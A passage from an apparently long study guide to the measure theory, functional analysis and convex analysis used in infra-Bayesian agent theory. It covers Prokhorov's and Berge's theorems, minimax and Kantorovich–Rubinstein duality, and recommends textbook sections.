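The proof doesn't cover rewards in [0,1] or outcomes in a ball, because the only subsets of those spaces that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. *A survey on topological properties of P(K) spaces* (2023) contains a short course with a version for all compact spaces. It derives the compactness from a result on extending finitely additive set functions, without the Riesz theorem or any other functional analysis.

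### Prokhorov's theorem

In Billingsley, the compact case follows from a theorem about all metric spaces. His Theorem 5.1 is the direct half of Prokhorov's theorem (he spells it Prohorov): every sequence in a tight family has a convergent subsequence. A family is tight if, for every ε > 0, some compact set carries at least 1 − ε of the mass of every measure in the family. If X is compact, then X itself is such a set for every ε, so ΔX is tight.

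This gives convergent subsequences but not a metric. Theorem 6.8 introduces the Prokhorov metric and shows that, on separable complete spaces, convergence in this metric is equivalent to weak convergence. Billingsley marks all of section 6 as optional on a first reading, so a reader who follows his advice will miss the half of the statement about the metric.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 takes about four pages, mostly to construct the limit measure. On a compact space the construction is a little simpler than in the book. We choose a countable base of open sets and let H be any finite union of their closures. A diagonal argument gives a subsequence along which the probability of every H converges to a number α(H).

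These numbers needn't be the probabilities we want. Take the point masses at ½ + 1/n on the interval [0,1]. The probability of [0,½] is 0 throughout, so α([0,½]) = 0, but the weak limit is the point mass at ½ and gives [0,½] probability 1. Billingsley corrects this in two moves:

β(G) = the supremum of α(H) over all H inside the open set G,

γ(M) = the infimum of β(G) over all open sets G that contain M.

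An open set that contains [0,½] also contains [0,½ + δ] for some δ > 0, and all but finitely many of the points ½ + 1/n lie in that interval. So β is 1 for every such open set, and γ([0,½]) = 1, as it should be.

Billingsley then shows in six steps that γ is a measure on the Borel sets. Compactness gives countable additivity, because if infinitely many open sets cover H, finitely many of them already do. Convergence follows from the portmanteau theorem (his Theorem 2.1), which lists five equivalent conditions for weak convergence. One is that for every open set G, the limit measure of G is at most the lower limit of P₁(G), P₂(G), ….

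This proof assumes measure-theoretic probability and the topology of metric spaces. It is the longest of the three if we count the sections it builds on, but it prepares the reader for Polish spaces, the setting of Appel's later work. In these spaces, a sequence of probability measures can lose mass in the limit unless it is tight. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … move off to infinity along the real line. In another of Billingsley's examples, part of the mass stays at 0 while the rest spreads evenly over [−n, n] and, in his word, "evaporates" as n grows.

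Theorem 5.1 also has a corollary that is useful on compact spaces. If a sequence of probability measures is tight and all its weakly convergent subsequences have the same limit, the whole sequence converges weakly to that limit. On a compact space, tightness holds automatically, so we only have to identify the limit.

### Riesz and Banach–Alaoglu

Aliprantis and Border treat a measure as a rule that assigns an expectation to each continuous function, as does Kechris in section 17 of his book. Let C(X) be the space of continuous real functions on X, and let ‖f‖ be the largest absolute value of f. The *dual* of C(X) consists of all continuous linear maps L from C(X) to the real numbers. Its *unit ball* consists of those with |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ for every f. Every probability measure belongs to this ball, because the average of f can't exceed ‖f‖ in absolute value.

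1. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, the unit ball is compact if convergence means that L(f) converges for each f separately. To see why, think of L as a list of values, one in the interval from −‖f‖ to ‖f‖ for each f. The product of all these intervals is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and the lists that come from linear maps form a closed part of it.
2. C(X) is separable because X is a compact metric space. Duvall (2016), in *Functional Analysis, Math 7320*, shows that the ball then has a metric, built from the values of L on a countable dense set of functions.
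3. Keep only the maps with L(1) = 1 and with L(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0. Each condition involves one function at a time, so it survives limits. The remaining set is closed in the ball, and therefore compact.
4. By the Riesz representation theorem, every map in this set is the expectation under exactly one probability measure. The set is therefore a copy of ΔX.

The Riesz theorem is the deep part. For a map L that is nonnegative on nonnegative functions, we define the measure of an open set U as the supremum of L(f) over continuous functions f with values between 0 and 1 whose support lies in U. For example, let L(f) on [0,1] be half of f(0) plus half of the average of f. Functions with support in (0,1] are zero at 0, so L(f) is half their average, and the supremum is ½. The set (0,1] therefore has measure ½, and the point 0 has the other ½. Billingsley's β is also defined as a supremum, but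 over closed sets instead of functions, so the two proofs have more steps in common than you would expect from their chapter titles.

Gigli proves a version for Polish spaces that shows what compactness contributes. A continuous linear map L on the bounded continuous functions comes from a signed measure if and only if L(fφₙ) tends to 0 for every f and every sequence φₙ that decreases to 0 at each point. Every L satisfies this condition on a compact space, by Dini's theorem, but some L fail it on the whole numbers. The unit ball of these maps is still weak-* compact there, so the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … have a limit point in it. That limit point doesn't come from a measure, for the same reason as the lower-limit rule that Appel's first proof missed.

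Bell needs only half a page for the compactness theorem once these results are available, and his footnotes give their places in the third edition of Aliprantis and Border. The metrizability of the ball is Theorem 6.30 (p. 239), the Riesz theorem for compact metrizable spaces is Corollary 14.15 (p. 498), and the compactness theorem itself is Theorem 15.11 (p. 513). (His reference to "Theorem 15.19" on p. 512, for the extreme points of ΔX, is probably a misprint for 15.9.)

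This route requires some functional analysis, but most of the 2020 infra-Bayesian sequence depends on that anyway, starting with the Riesz theorem. Prokhorov's theorem also becomes easier. Bell places a separable metric space inside a countable product of intervals, which is compact, finds a limit measure there, and uses tightness to show that all of that measure's mass lies in the original space. Delatte's *Lecture 16. Prokhorov's theorem* (2022) also starts from the Riesz theorem.

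### Two meanings of "weak"

What probabilists call weak convergence of measures on a compact metric space X is what functional analysts call *weak-\** convergence. In a Banach space V, a sequence converges weakly if its values converge under every continuous linear map from V to the real numbers. If V is the dual of another space W, weak-\* convergence requires this only for the maps given by elements of W. The signed measures on X are the dual of C(X), so weak-\* convergence of measures means that their integrals converge for every continuous function on X, which is the probabilists' definition.

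The analysts' weak convergence of measures is much stricter. It also requires μₙ(B) to converge to μ(B) for every Borel set B, so the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … do not converge to the point mass at 1. As Tausk points out, all the point masses are isolated from one another in the corresponding topology.

ΔX also loses compactness in the analysts' weak topology, unless X is finite. Take a sequence of point masses at distinct points. Given any subsequence, let B contain every other point of it. The probability of B alternates between 0 and 1 along that subsequence, so the subsequence doesn't converge.

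The 2020 sequence is easy to misread here because it introduces the signed measures as the dual of C(X), as analysts do, but then gives them "the weak topology" in the probabilists' sense. The notation list at the top of the post correctly defines convergence through bounded continuous functions, but it is presented as optional.

The misreading makes the first theorem of the post false. The theorem is about pairs (m, b) of a signed measure and a constant, where b is at least the total size of the negative part of m. According to the theorem, every continuous linear map that is nonnegative on these pairs has the form c·(m(f) + b), where c ≥ 0 and f is a continuous function with values in [0,1]. On X = [0,1], the map from (m, b) to m({1}) + b is linear, nonnegative on the pairs, and continuous in the analysts' weak topology. But no continuous f produces it, since f would have to be 1 at 1 and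 0 everywhere else. In the intended topology the map isn't continuous, because the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, … converge to the point mass at 1 while m({1}) stays 0 along the sequence, and the theorem is true. The later claim that bounded scales keep the minimal points in a compact set also fails under the misreading.

The post originally used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance and later replaced it with weak convergence. This makes no difference on ΔX, but it does on the space of all signed measures, because no metric induces the weak-\* topology there when X is infinite. Arguments with sequences are still safe as long as the measures have bounded total variation.

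The books and notes use different names for weak convergence. Bell writes "narrow", Tausk writes "weak\*", and Gigli offers "weak", "narrow" and "vague" as synonyms. Tausk reserves "vague" for a separate topology. Vague convergence, in its usual form, requires integrals to converge only for continuous functions that vanish far away, so the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … converge vaguely to the zero measure. On a compact space the two topologies coincide. Total variation also differs by a factor of 2 between conventions. Two different point masses are at distance 2 in Tausk's total variation norm, but their total variation distance, defined as the largest difference in probability, is 1.

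### What to read in the books

Billingsley says he wrote the second edition "with students in mind", as preparation for "the industrial-strength treatises now available". A reviewer in *The Statistician*, quoted by the publisher, considered the book a classic but said it now gives researchers only an initial grounding. That is enough for work on agents, for which the relevant parts are sections 1, 2 and 5 and the two pages on the Prokhorov metric in section 6, about 27 pages altogether.

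Chapters 2 and 3, roughly a hundred pages, can wait. They cover C, the continuous functions on [0,1], and D, a space of functions with jumps, and their main applications are to random walks and Brownian motion. These spaces need their own chapters because checking finitely many coordinates at a time isn't enough to establish convergence in them. Billingsley's example is a narrow tent function that rises from 0 to 1 on the interval [0, 1/n] and returns to 0 by 2/n. At any finite set of times the tents are eventually 0, but each still reaches a height of 1, so they don't converge to the zero function in C. Billingsley shows that checking finitely many coordinates at a time is enough for infinite sequences of real numbers, and destinies behave like these sequences. Someone studying agents in continuous time would need both chapters.

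Chapter 8 of Bogachev's *Measure Theory* (volume 2, 2007) is better for looking things up than for a first reading. It begins with general topological spaces, reaches metric spaces in section 8.3 and Prokhorov's theorem in 8.6, and more than half of its 92 pages are supplements and exercises. For infra-Bayesian work, it has the advantage of also treating signed measures, while Billingsley's chapters are about probability measures. The P(K) survey recommends Bogachev as the more concise alternative to Fremlin's treatise, "where there is nearly everything".

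Bogachev's *Weak Convergence of Measures* (2018) is easier to start with. It is 286 pages long and covers measures on Euclidean space first, then metric spaces, then general topological spaces. It includes the necessary background from measure theory and functional analysis, and more than 100 exercises with hints, solutions or references. The publisher says it is for graduate students and researchers in probability theory and functional analysis. Of Bogachev's two books, this is the better one to buy for the compactness theorem.

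K. R. Parthasarathy's *Probability Measures on Metric Spaces* (1967) is an older alternative to Billingsley. *Mathematical Reviews* called it "a very readable book" from which a student could learn the subject. Chapters 1 and 2 cover Borel sets, regularity, tightness, and the metrizability and compactness theorems. Much of the rest is about measures on groups and Hilbert spaces, which the agent papers don't use. Richard Dudley's *Real Analysis and Probability* (2002) develops analysis before probability, so it suits a reader who lacks the measure theory that Billingsley assumes. Gigli recommends Dudley and Bogachev together as "beautiful textbooks".

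Several shorter texts cover the same ground. Chapon's *Convergence of Probability Measures* (2025), lecture notes from Toulouse with the same title as Billingsley's book, finishes Prokhorov's theorem on page 23. Billingsley's lectures, *Weak Convergence of Measures* (1971), are 31 pages long, including four pages of bibliography. A library search for this title will also bring up Bogachev. Tausk's notes are longer and require some functional analysis and general topology, but they state results for signed measures wherever possible and have an appendix on the Riesz theorem.

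Gigli and Bell are the quickest combination for a reader who wants only the compactness theorem for all compact metric spaces. Gigli's first eight pages go from the definition of a measure to the Riesz theorem, and Bell's half page completes the argument except for the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, whose proof is in Duvall's notes. Gigli's proofs are dense, and one step in the proof of the Riesz theorem cites "xxx" instead of his Lemma 3.5, the result that closed sets approximate Borel sets from inside.

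## Convex sets and set-valued maps: Aliprantis and Border

Aliprantis and Border's *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* (2006) is the best textbook for learning Berge's maximum theorem for use with infra-Bayesian agents. Such an agent's policy and a hypothesis together determine a credal set, and the agent plans for the worst measure in it. Gelb asks whether the agent's worst-case loss changes continuously as the policy changes. Economists have a similar question about a consumer who picks the best bundle of goods from a budget set determined by prices and income. They ask whether the consumer's best attainable utility changes continuously as prices change, and Berge's theorem answers both questions.

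The book grew out of a 1989–90 seminar on mathematical economics at Caltech, but in the preface to the first edition Aliprantis and Border call it "a book of mathematics, not of economics". It contains few applications, and readers don't need to know any economics.

### Which pages to read

References to the book have to name the edition. The 1999 second edition renumbered almost every result, which Aliprantis and Border admit made the first edition obsolete. The third edition put convex analysis in its own chapter, chapter 7. The page numbers below come from the third edition's table of contents.

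| Chapter | Read | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Topology (21–68) | topological spaces to nets, 23–31; continuous functions to the product topology, 36–52 | filters, Stone–Čech compactification, paracompact spaces |
| 3. Metrizable spaces (69–126) | metric spaces to uniform continuity, 70–78; compactness and countable products, 85–89; the Cantor set, 98–100; Hausdorff distance, 109–118; spaces of continuous functions, 123–126 | Baire category, contraction mappings, uniformities |
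| 5. Topological vector spaces (163–224) | linear topologies, 163–167; convex sets to dual pairs, 181–212 | metrizable vector spaces, polars, the Mackey topology |
| 6. Normed spaces (225–250) | norms and duals, 225–231; weak topologies and evaluation, 235–242 | adjoints, projections, Hilbert spaces |
| 7. Convexity (251–310) | semicontinuous convex functions, 254–257; support functionals and extreme points, 288–298 | the Bishop–Phelps theorem, polytopes, exposed points |
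| 17. Correspondences (555–590) | definitions to the maximum theorem, 555–570; fixed points, 577–584 | demicontinuity, contraction correspondences, continuous selectors |

The selection is about 150 of the 290 pages in these chapters. It includes the section on the Cantor set because, with finitely many actions and observations, the space of destinies is homeomorphic to the Cantor set (unless there is only one possible action–observation pair).

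Readers can skip most of the other chapters. Chapters 8 and 9 cover ordered vector spaces, 10 to 13 develop measure and integration from the start, 16 covers spaces of sequences, and 19 and 20 cover Markov processes and ergodic theory. Some theorems that the agent papers cite have their own sections in these chapters and are easy to look up, such as the Stone–Weierstrass theorem (p. 352) and Carathéodory's extension theorem (p. 381). Zorn's lemma is on p. 15. Chapters 14 and 15 contain the compactness theorem for ΔX, and chapter 18 covers measurable correspondences.

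### Telling two beliefs apart

Let C be a closed convex set and x a point outside it. By the Hahn–Banach separation theorem, there is a continuous linear function whose value at x is below all its values on C, with a gap in between. In the plane, this means a straight line can pass between x and C. The theorem holds in every locally convex space, meaning a topological vector space in which each neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point.

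The signed measures on a compact metric space form a locally convex space under the weak-\* topology, and every continuous linear function on them is an expectation m ↦ m(f) for some continuous f. The section on dual pairs (p. 211) covers this.

If two credal sets differ, one of them contains a measure μ that lies outside the other, so some continuous payoff has a lower expectation under μ than under any measure in the other set. The two sets therefore give that payoff different worst-case values. For example, the credal set for the urn with at most 25 red balls in 100 excludes a measure that gives red probability 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.6 under this measure, but at least 0.75 under every measure in the credal set.

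Both conditions on C matter. For the urn with either at most 25 or at least 75 red balls, adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst case of any bet, so no bet can distinguish the two-piece set from the whole interval from 0 to 1. If we take the infimum as the worst case, no bet can distinguish the open interval (0, 0.25) from the closed interval [0, 0.25] either.

The *support functional* of a credal set gives each payoff's largest expectation over the set. By the separation theorem, it determines the set. In a normed space, the Hausdorff distance between two bounded closed convex sets is the largest difference between their support functionals over linear functions of norm at most 1. For example, if the probability of red ranges from 0 to 0.25 for one urn and from 0 to 0.4 for another, the Hausdorff distance and the difference between the largest probabilities of red are both 0.15. Aliprantis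 and Border's section on this link (p. 292) is good preparation for Appel's comparison of two distances between infradistributions, one based on sets and the other on values.

### Continuity for set-valued maps

A correspondence φ can fail to be continuous in two ways, with different consequences for an agent. Suppose the bird pulls Lever 2 with probability ε and Lever 1 otherwise, and a hypothesis assigns each ε a set φ(ε) of possible expected losses.

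In the first case, φ(0) contains only 0.1, but φ(ε) is the interval [0.1, 1] for every ε > 0. *Upper hemicontinuity* rules out this sudden growth by requiring every open set that contains φ(0) to contain φ(ε) for all small enough ε. The worst-case loss jumps from 0.1 to 1, but the bird still has a best policy, ε = 0.

In the second case, φ(0) is [0.1, 1] and φ(ε) contains only 0.1 + 0.4ε for ε > 0, so the set suddenly shrinks as ε moves away from 0. *Lower hemicontinuity* rules this out by requiring that any open set that meets φ(0) also meets φ(ε) for all small enough ε. The worst-case loss is 1 at ε = 0 and 0.1 + 0.4ε for ε > 0. The bird therefore has no best policy, because it can always do better by choosing a smaller positive ε.

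A correspondence is continuous if it has both properties everywhere. (Many authors write "semicontinuous" for "hemicontinuous".) Berge's theorem then reads as follows. Let φ be a continuous correspondence from X to a metric space Y whose values are nonempty and compact, and let u(x, y) be a continuous real function. Then

v(x) = the maximum of u(x, y) over all y in φ(x)

is continuous. The set of points y that attain the maximum is nonempty and compact, and it varies upper hemicontinuously with x.

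*Historical Note on Berge's Maximum Theorem* (2018) describes Claude Berge's two-part proof that the maximum v is continuous. If φ is lower hemicontinuous, then v(x) stays above v(x₀) − ε for x near any x₀. If φ is also upper hemicontinuous with compact values, v(x) stays below v(x₀) + ε as well.

Lower hemicontinuity is enough for a best policy to exist. It makes the worst-case loss lower semicontinuous, meaning the loss can jump down at a point but not up. Such a function attains its minimum on a compact set, and the set of minimisers is closed.

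### Gelb's Proposition 2 from Berge's theorem

In Gelb's proposition, a hypothesis Λ comes from a set of environments. It sends each deterministic policy π to the credal set Λ(π) of measures on destinies that these environments can produce with π. The loss may itself depend on the policy, so g(π) is a continuous function on destinies with values between 0 and 1, and g is continuous in π. The proposition is that the worst-case expected loss

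V(π) = the maximum of m(g(π)) over all m in Λ(π)

is continuous in π. To apply Berge's theorem, we let X be the set of policies and Y the set of probability measures on destinies, with φ = Λ and u(π, m) = m(g(π)). There are three conditions to check.

1. **The values are nonempty and compact.** Each Λ(π) is a nonempty closed subset of the space of probability measures on destinies, and that space is compact.

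2. **Λ is continuous.** Let πₙ converge to π. For deterministic policies this means that, after each history, πₙ eventually takes the same action as π. There are only finitely many histories shorter than T, so from some n on the two policies agree on all of them. In any environment, they then give the same probability to every history of length T. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 varies by at most γ^T among destinies that begin with the same such history, so its expectations under the two policies differ by at most γ^T. This bound is the same for all environments. Taking mixtures and limits doesn't increase it, so the Hausdorff distance between Λ(πₙ) and Λ(π) is at most γ^T.

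3. **u is continuous in both variables together.** If πₙ → π and mₙ → m, then

|mₙ(g(πₙ)) − m(g(π))| ≤ sup |g(πₙ) − g(π)| + |mₙ(g(π)) − m(g(π))|.

The first term tends to 0 because g is continuous, and the second because mₙ converges weakly.

Step 2 gives continuity in Hausdorff distance, while Berge's theorem requires a continuous correspondence. These are equivalent for compact values. *Topologies on Functions and Correspondences*, a chapter of a book on fixed points for economists, describes the general principle that a compact-valued correspondence is continuous exactly when it is continuous as a function into the space of compact sets, with a suitable topology. When Y is a metric space, the Hausdorff distance gives that topology. So all the conditions of Berge's theorem hold, and V is continuous.

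For example, suppose the hypothesis allows any probability of seeds between 0.6 and 0.9 on Lever 1 and only 0.3 on Lever 3. The policy πₙ pulls Lever 1 for n steps and Lever 3 from then on. Its worst-case loss is 0.4(1 − γⁿ) + 0.7γⁿ = 0.4 + 0.3γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the loss is about 0.505 for n = 10 and 0.403 for n = 44. As n grows, it approaches 0.4, the worst-case loss of always pulling Lever 1.

Gelb's proof has the same two halves as Berge's. For the lower bound, Gelb takes a worst measure for π and approaches it with measures from the sets Λ(πₙ). For the upper bound, Gelb takes worst measures for the πₙ and passes to a subsequence that converges to a measure in Λ(π). *Correspondences and Hemicontinuity* (2016) proves Berge's theorem for Euclidean spaces by much the same method, using "companion sequences". It is a good place to see the argument without measures.

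The detour through Berge does clarify two details of the post. Gelb uses the Heine–Cantor theorem to control g(πₙ), but step 3 shows that continuity of g at the single policy π is enough. Gelb's proof that Λ is continuous ends by noting that the measures converge in each environment separately, which would not be enough if convergence were much slower in some environments than in others. The argument works because the bound γ^T holds for all environments at once.

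Unlike Gelb's proposition, Berge's theorem also implies that if mₙ is a worst measure for πₙ and mₙ converges to m, then m is a worst measure for π. But readers who learn the theorem still have to do step 2 by hand, the only step that uses anything specific to agents.

### Fixed points

The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives conditions under which a correspondence φ from a set K to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point x with x ∈ φ(x). K must be a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space (Hausdorff means that any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods). The correspondence must have nonempty convex values and a closed graph. On a metric space, a closed graph means that if xₙ → x, yₙ → y and each yₙ is in φ(xₙ), then y is in φ(x).

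Forecasts that affect their own outcome are a natural use. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of seeds, and the feeder gives seeds if p is below ½ and withholds them if p is above ½. Only ½ can then be a correct forecast. If the feeder may give seeds with any probability at p = ½, then φ(½) is the interval [0, 1], all the conditions hold, and ½ is the fixed point. If the feeder must either give or withhold seeds with certainty, then φ(½) is {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there is no fixed point even though the graph is still closed.

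Here K is an interval, so Kakutani's original theorem for Euclidean spaces is enough. A forecast about destinies is a point in an infinite-dimensional space, so we need the extension that Glicksberg (1952) proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* and Ky Fan also found that year. The set of probability measures on destinies satisfies the conditions on K. Aliprantis and Border cover fixed-point theorems from p. 581.

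### Sion's minimax theorem

Appel and Kosoy rely on Sion's minimax theorem, but none of the five books has a section on minimax theorems. The tools above are enough to prove a version with slightly stronger assumptions. Suppose one player chooses x from a compact convex set to minimise u(x, y), and the other chooses y from a compact convex set to maximise it, where u is continuous, convex in x and concave in y.

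For each y, the best replies x form a convex set, and by Berge's theorem they have a closed graph. The same holds for the best replies to x. The fixed-point theorem then gives a pair (x\*, y\*) in which each choice is a best reply to the other, so

min over x of max over y ≤ max over y of u(x\*, y) = u(x\*, y\*) = min over x of u(x, y\*) ≤ max over y of min over x.

The opposite inequality always holds, since moving second is never a disadvantage. So the order of the moves makes no difference.

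Compactness is essential. Suppose two players each choose a probability distribution over the whole numbers and draw a number from it, and the larger number wins. If one player announces a distribution first, the other can always name a number large enough to win with probability above 0.99, even though the payoff is linear in each distribution.

Sion's theorem needs only one of the two sets to be compact, and it weakens continuity to semicontinuity and convexity to quasi-convexity. Hidetoshi Komiya's *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (1988) is probably the best source, because it is three pages long and doesn't use fixed points. Many applications don't need Sion's full theorem. Glicksberg had already derived a minimax theorem for continuous games, in which both players choose randomly from compact sets and the payoff is continuous. The swap in Appel and Kosoy has this form whenever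 the quantity they average is continuous.

### Convex duality

Legendre–Fenchel duality, which Appel uses to turn infradistributions into concave functionals, is also missing from the section headings of Aliprantis and Border. Chapter 7 covers subgradients and support functionals, which are closely related to it.

Suppose we know the worst-case value h(f) of every payoff f between 0 and 1, and want to recover the pairs (m, b) of a measure and a constant. A pair can belong to the belief only if it never pushes a value below the worst case, so m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. The smallest constant that m can carry is therefore

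b(m) = the supremum over f of h(f) − m(f).

Up to signs, this is the Legendre–Fenchel conjugate of h.

In the urn with at most 25 red balls, the supremum is 0 for the measure that gives red probability 0.2, so this measure belongs to the belief without an added constant. For the measure that gives red probability 0.4, the supremum is 0.15. It occurs at the bet on black, which is worth 0.75 in the worst case but 0.6 under this measure. We can add this measure to the belief without changing any worst-case value if its constant is at least 0.15.

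By the duality theorem, if h is concave and upper semicontinuous, then h(f) equals the infimum of m(f) + b(m) over all signed measures m. The proof again uses Hahn–Banach separation. The region on and below the graph of h is closed and convex, so a hyperplane separates it from any point above the graph. If the hyperplane is not vertical, it is the graph of a function of the form m(f) + b. Most of the extra work is in handling the vertical case.

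Border's course notes, *Ec 181* (2020), are the natural next step. Border lists Fenchel conjugacy among the topics and concentrates on finite-dimensional spaces, but tries to avoid arguments that depend on the dimension. He also recommends three textbooks, by Aubin, by Hiriart-Urruty and Lemaréchal, and by Borwein and Lewis. Infradistributions over destinies require the infinite-dimensional theory, for which *Convex Analysis and Variational Problems* by Ekeland and Temam (1976), listed in Border's bibliography, is a better choice. It also treats minimax problems.

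### As a first text

Peter Frazier, who knew "squat" about the subject before reading the book, called it "clear and easy to follow without being slow paced" in a 2008 Goodreads review and preferred its treatment of weak-\* convergence to Billingsley's. One enthusiastic review is weak evidence, and the harshest published remarks may be in the book's own prefaces. Aliprantis and Border concede that they included material they "cannot honestly say is necessary" to modern economic theory. They had received "many complaints" by the second edition, and in the third they thank a student for catching "uncountably many errors" in the second.

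The order of the chapters is a bigger obstacle for a beginner. General topological spaces come before metric spaces. Nets, which generalise sequences, appear on p. 29, although ordinary sequences are enough for proofs in every space in the compact theory of agents. The chapter on correspondences (set-valued maps) doesn't begin until p. 555. The table of contents lists no exercises.

*Real Analysis with Economic Applications* (Ok, 2007) is the better first book for someone who has not yet studied metric spaces. It begins with sets and real numbers, and it also covers the maximum theorem and Kakutani's theorem. It is 805 pages long, with forty to fifty exercises in each chapter according to an endorsement on Princeton University Press's site. Readers who only need the vocabulary can start with Border's short introductions to metric spaces, topology and correspondences on his course page.

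For functional analysis alone, the usual choices are Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* and Rudin's *Functional Analysis*. *A compilation of reference books*, an informal reading list, describes Kreyszig as less rigorous than Rudin and the usual book for engineers and physicists. It matters more here that Kreyszig works almost entirely with norms, because on an infinite space no norm gives the weak-\* topology on signed measures. Rudin starts with topological vector spaces, and his third chapter covers the separation theorems, weak topologies and the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. Neither book covers correspondences, so a reader of Rudin would still need the first sixteen pages of chapter 17 in Aliprantis and Border.

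## Distances between beliefs: Villani and shorter sources

The Hausdorff distance between two credal sets depends on which distance we use between single measures. Gelb's proof that worst-case loss is continuous in the policy works with Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance but not with total variation distance. Villani's *Optimal Transport* (2009) is the standard book on KR distance and related distances, but the agent papers require only a few pages of it.

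### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

We can think of a probability measure μ as a pile of earth with total mass 1 that we want to reshape into another pile ν. A *transport plan* is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. It specifies how much earth goes from each place x to each place y. The *Wasserstein-1 distance* W₁(μ, ν) is the smallest mean distance E[d(x, y)] over all plans.

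We can also compare μ and ν through their expectations. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y. For any such f and any plan,

μ(f) − ν(f) = E[f(x) − f(y)] ≤ E[d(x, y)].

Every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound on W₁, and every transport plan gives an upper bound. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the theorem that the best lower bound equals the best upper bound.

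On a compact metric space, the theorem follows from Sion's minimax theorem. Let one player choose any probability measure p on pairs (x, y), and let the other choose continuous functions φ and ψ. The first player wants to minimise, and the second to maximise,

E_p[d(x, y) − φ(x) + ψ(y)] + μ(φ) − ν(ψ).

1. Suppose the minimiser commits first. If p isn't a transport plan from μ to ν, the maximiser can make the payoff as large as they like. If it is, φ and ψ cancel and leave the mean distance. The value is therefore W₁(μ, ν).
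2. Suppose the maximiser commits first. The minimiser then puts all the mass on a pair where d(x, y) − φ(x) + ψ(y) is smallest. Adding a constant to φ doesn't change the payoff, so we can take this smallest value to be 0. The payoff is then μ(φ) − ν(ψ), and φ(x) ≤ ψ(y) + d(x, y) for every pair.
3. Let f(x) be the minimum of ψ(y) + d(x, y) over y. This function is 1-Lipschitz and lies between φ and ψ, so μ(f) − ν(f) is at least μ(φ) − ν(ψ). The maximiser can therefore use f in place of both functions.
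4. The payoff is linear in each player's choice, and the set of measures p is compact. By Sion's theorem the order of the moves doesn't matter, so the two values are equal.

Villani's chapter on duality is much longer because it covers general costs and Polish spaces. The agent papers define KR distance through test functions, so their proofs rarely use the duality theorem. The theorem is mainly useful for calculations, where a well-chosen transport plan and test function together determine the distance.

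### Two policies that part after ten steps

Suppose γ = 1/2, π always pulls Lever 1, and π′ pulls Lever 1 ten times and Lever 3 from then on. Because both policies face the same feeder, we can pair their destinies so that their first ten observations match. Paired destinies then first differ at step 10 (counting from 0), where the actions differ, so their distance is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. This plan shows that W₁ is at most 1/1024.

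For the lower bound, let f be 1/1024 on destinies with Lever 3 at step 10 and 0 on all others. If two destinies have different values of f, they differ at step 10 or earlier, so their distance is at least 1/1024 and f is 1-Lipschitz. The expectation of f is 0 under π and 1/1024 under π′. The distance between π and π′ is therefore exactly 1/1024, or about 0.001.

The total variation distance is 1, because the event "Lever 3 at step 10" has probability 0 under π and 1 under π′. Total variation is also a transport distance, but one in which every move counts as 1, however short. *Integral Probability Metrics*, a page of online notes, presents both distances as the largest difference in expectation over a class of test functions. For total variation, the class can be all measurable functions with values between 0 and 1, with no limit on how steeply they change.

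The KR distance is more informative for an agent with a discounted loss. If the metric and the loss use the same γ, the total loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the KR distance bounds the difference in expected loss. Here the expected losses are 0.1 for π and 0.1 + 0.6/1024 for π′, a difference of about 0.0006.

The KR distance between two fixed policies depends on the discount γ. For this pair it is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. Changing γ doesn't change which sequences converge, but a bound computed for one discount can become useless as γ approaches 1, the limit in Gelb's definition of learnability.

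A simple inequality connects the two distances on destinies. For any T,

KR distance ≤ γ^T + total variation distance between the first T steps.

To see this, match up histories of length T as far as their probabilities allow. The matched mass moves a distance of at most γ^T. The unmatched mass equals the total variation distance over those steps, and it moves at most 1. If the probability of every history converges, we can make the right-hand side as small as we like by choosing a large T and then going far enough along the sequence. So weak convergence on destinies implies KR convergence, and you don't need a textbook for the proof.

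### The distance in Gelb's definitions

Gelb's Proposition 1 is that the map from a policy to its credal set is continuous. This is false under total variation. Let πₙ again pull Lever 1 for n steps and Lever 3 from then on, so that πₙ converges to π. Let the hypothesis contain only Gelb's feeder, so that each credal set contains a single measure. For every n, the total variation distance between the measures for πₙ and π is 1, so the Hausdorff distance between the credal sets is also 1.

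Gelb's definitions nevertheless specify total variation distance. The post that states the proposition extends this distance to credal sets by the Hausdorff construction and uses the result to define the topology on credal sets over destinies. The proof, in the companion post, uses the KR metric instead. It therefore establishes a true statement about KR distance, but not the proposition as the definitions specify it.

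The printed formula is also unsuitable for destinies. It is half the sum of |P₁(x) − P₂(x)| over all points x, and this sum is zero when each individual destiny has probability zero under both measures, even if the measures are very different.

The choice of distance also affects which sets count as credal sets, because credal sets have to be closed. The set of measures under which seeds arrive infinitely often with probability 1 is closed under total variation, because convergence in total variation preserves the probability of every event, but it isn't closed under weak convergence. The set is also convex, so with total variation it would count as a credal set, but it has no worst measure. Delaying the first seeds by n steps gives a total loss of at least 1 − γⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, but an expected loss of exactly 1 would require a destiny without any seeds.

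Gelb's Lemma 4, that every credal set contains a worst measure for each continuous loss, would therefore also fail. Replacing "total variation" with "KR" wherever the measures are on destinies fixes this. Gelb's examples with urns and other finite sets need no change, since both distances give the same closed sets there.

### The definition Appel withdrew

Appel's theory of infradistributions takes place in the vector space of all signed measures, where some sets can have negative mass. The post that introduces it originally gave this space a KR metric. On [0,1], consider the signed measures

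mₙ = n(δ at 1/n² minus δ at 0),

where δ stands for a point mass. For any 1-Lipschitz function f,

|mₙ(f)| = n·|f(1/n²) − f(0)| ≤ n · 1/n² = 1/n.

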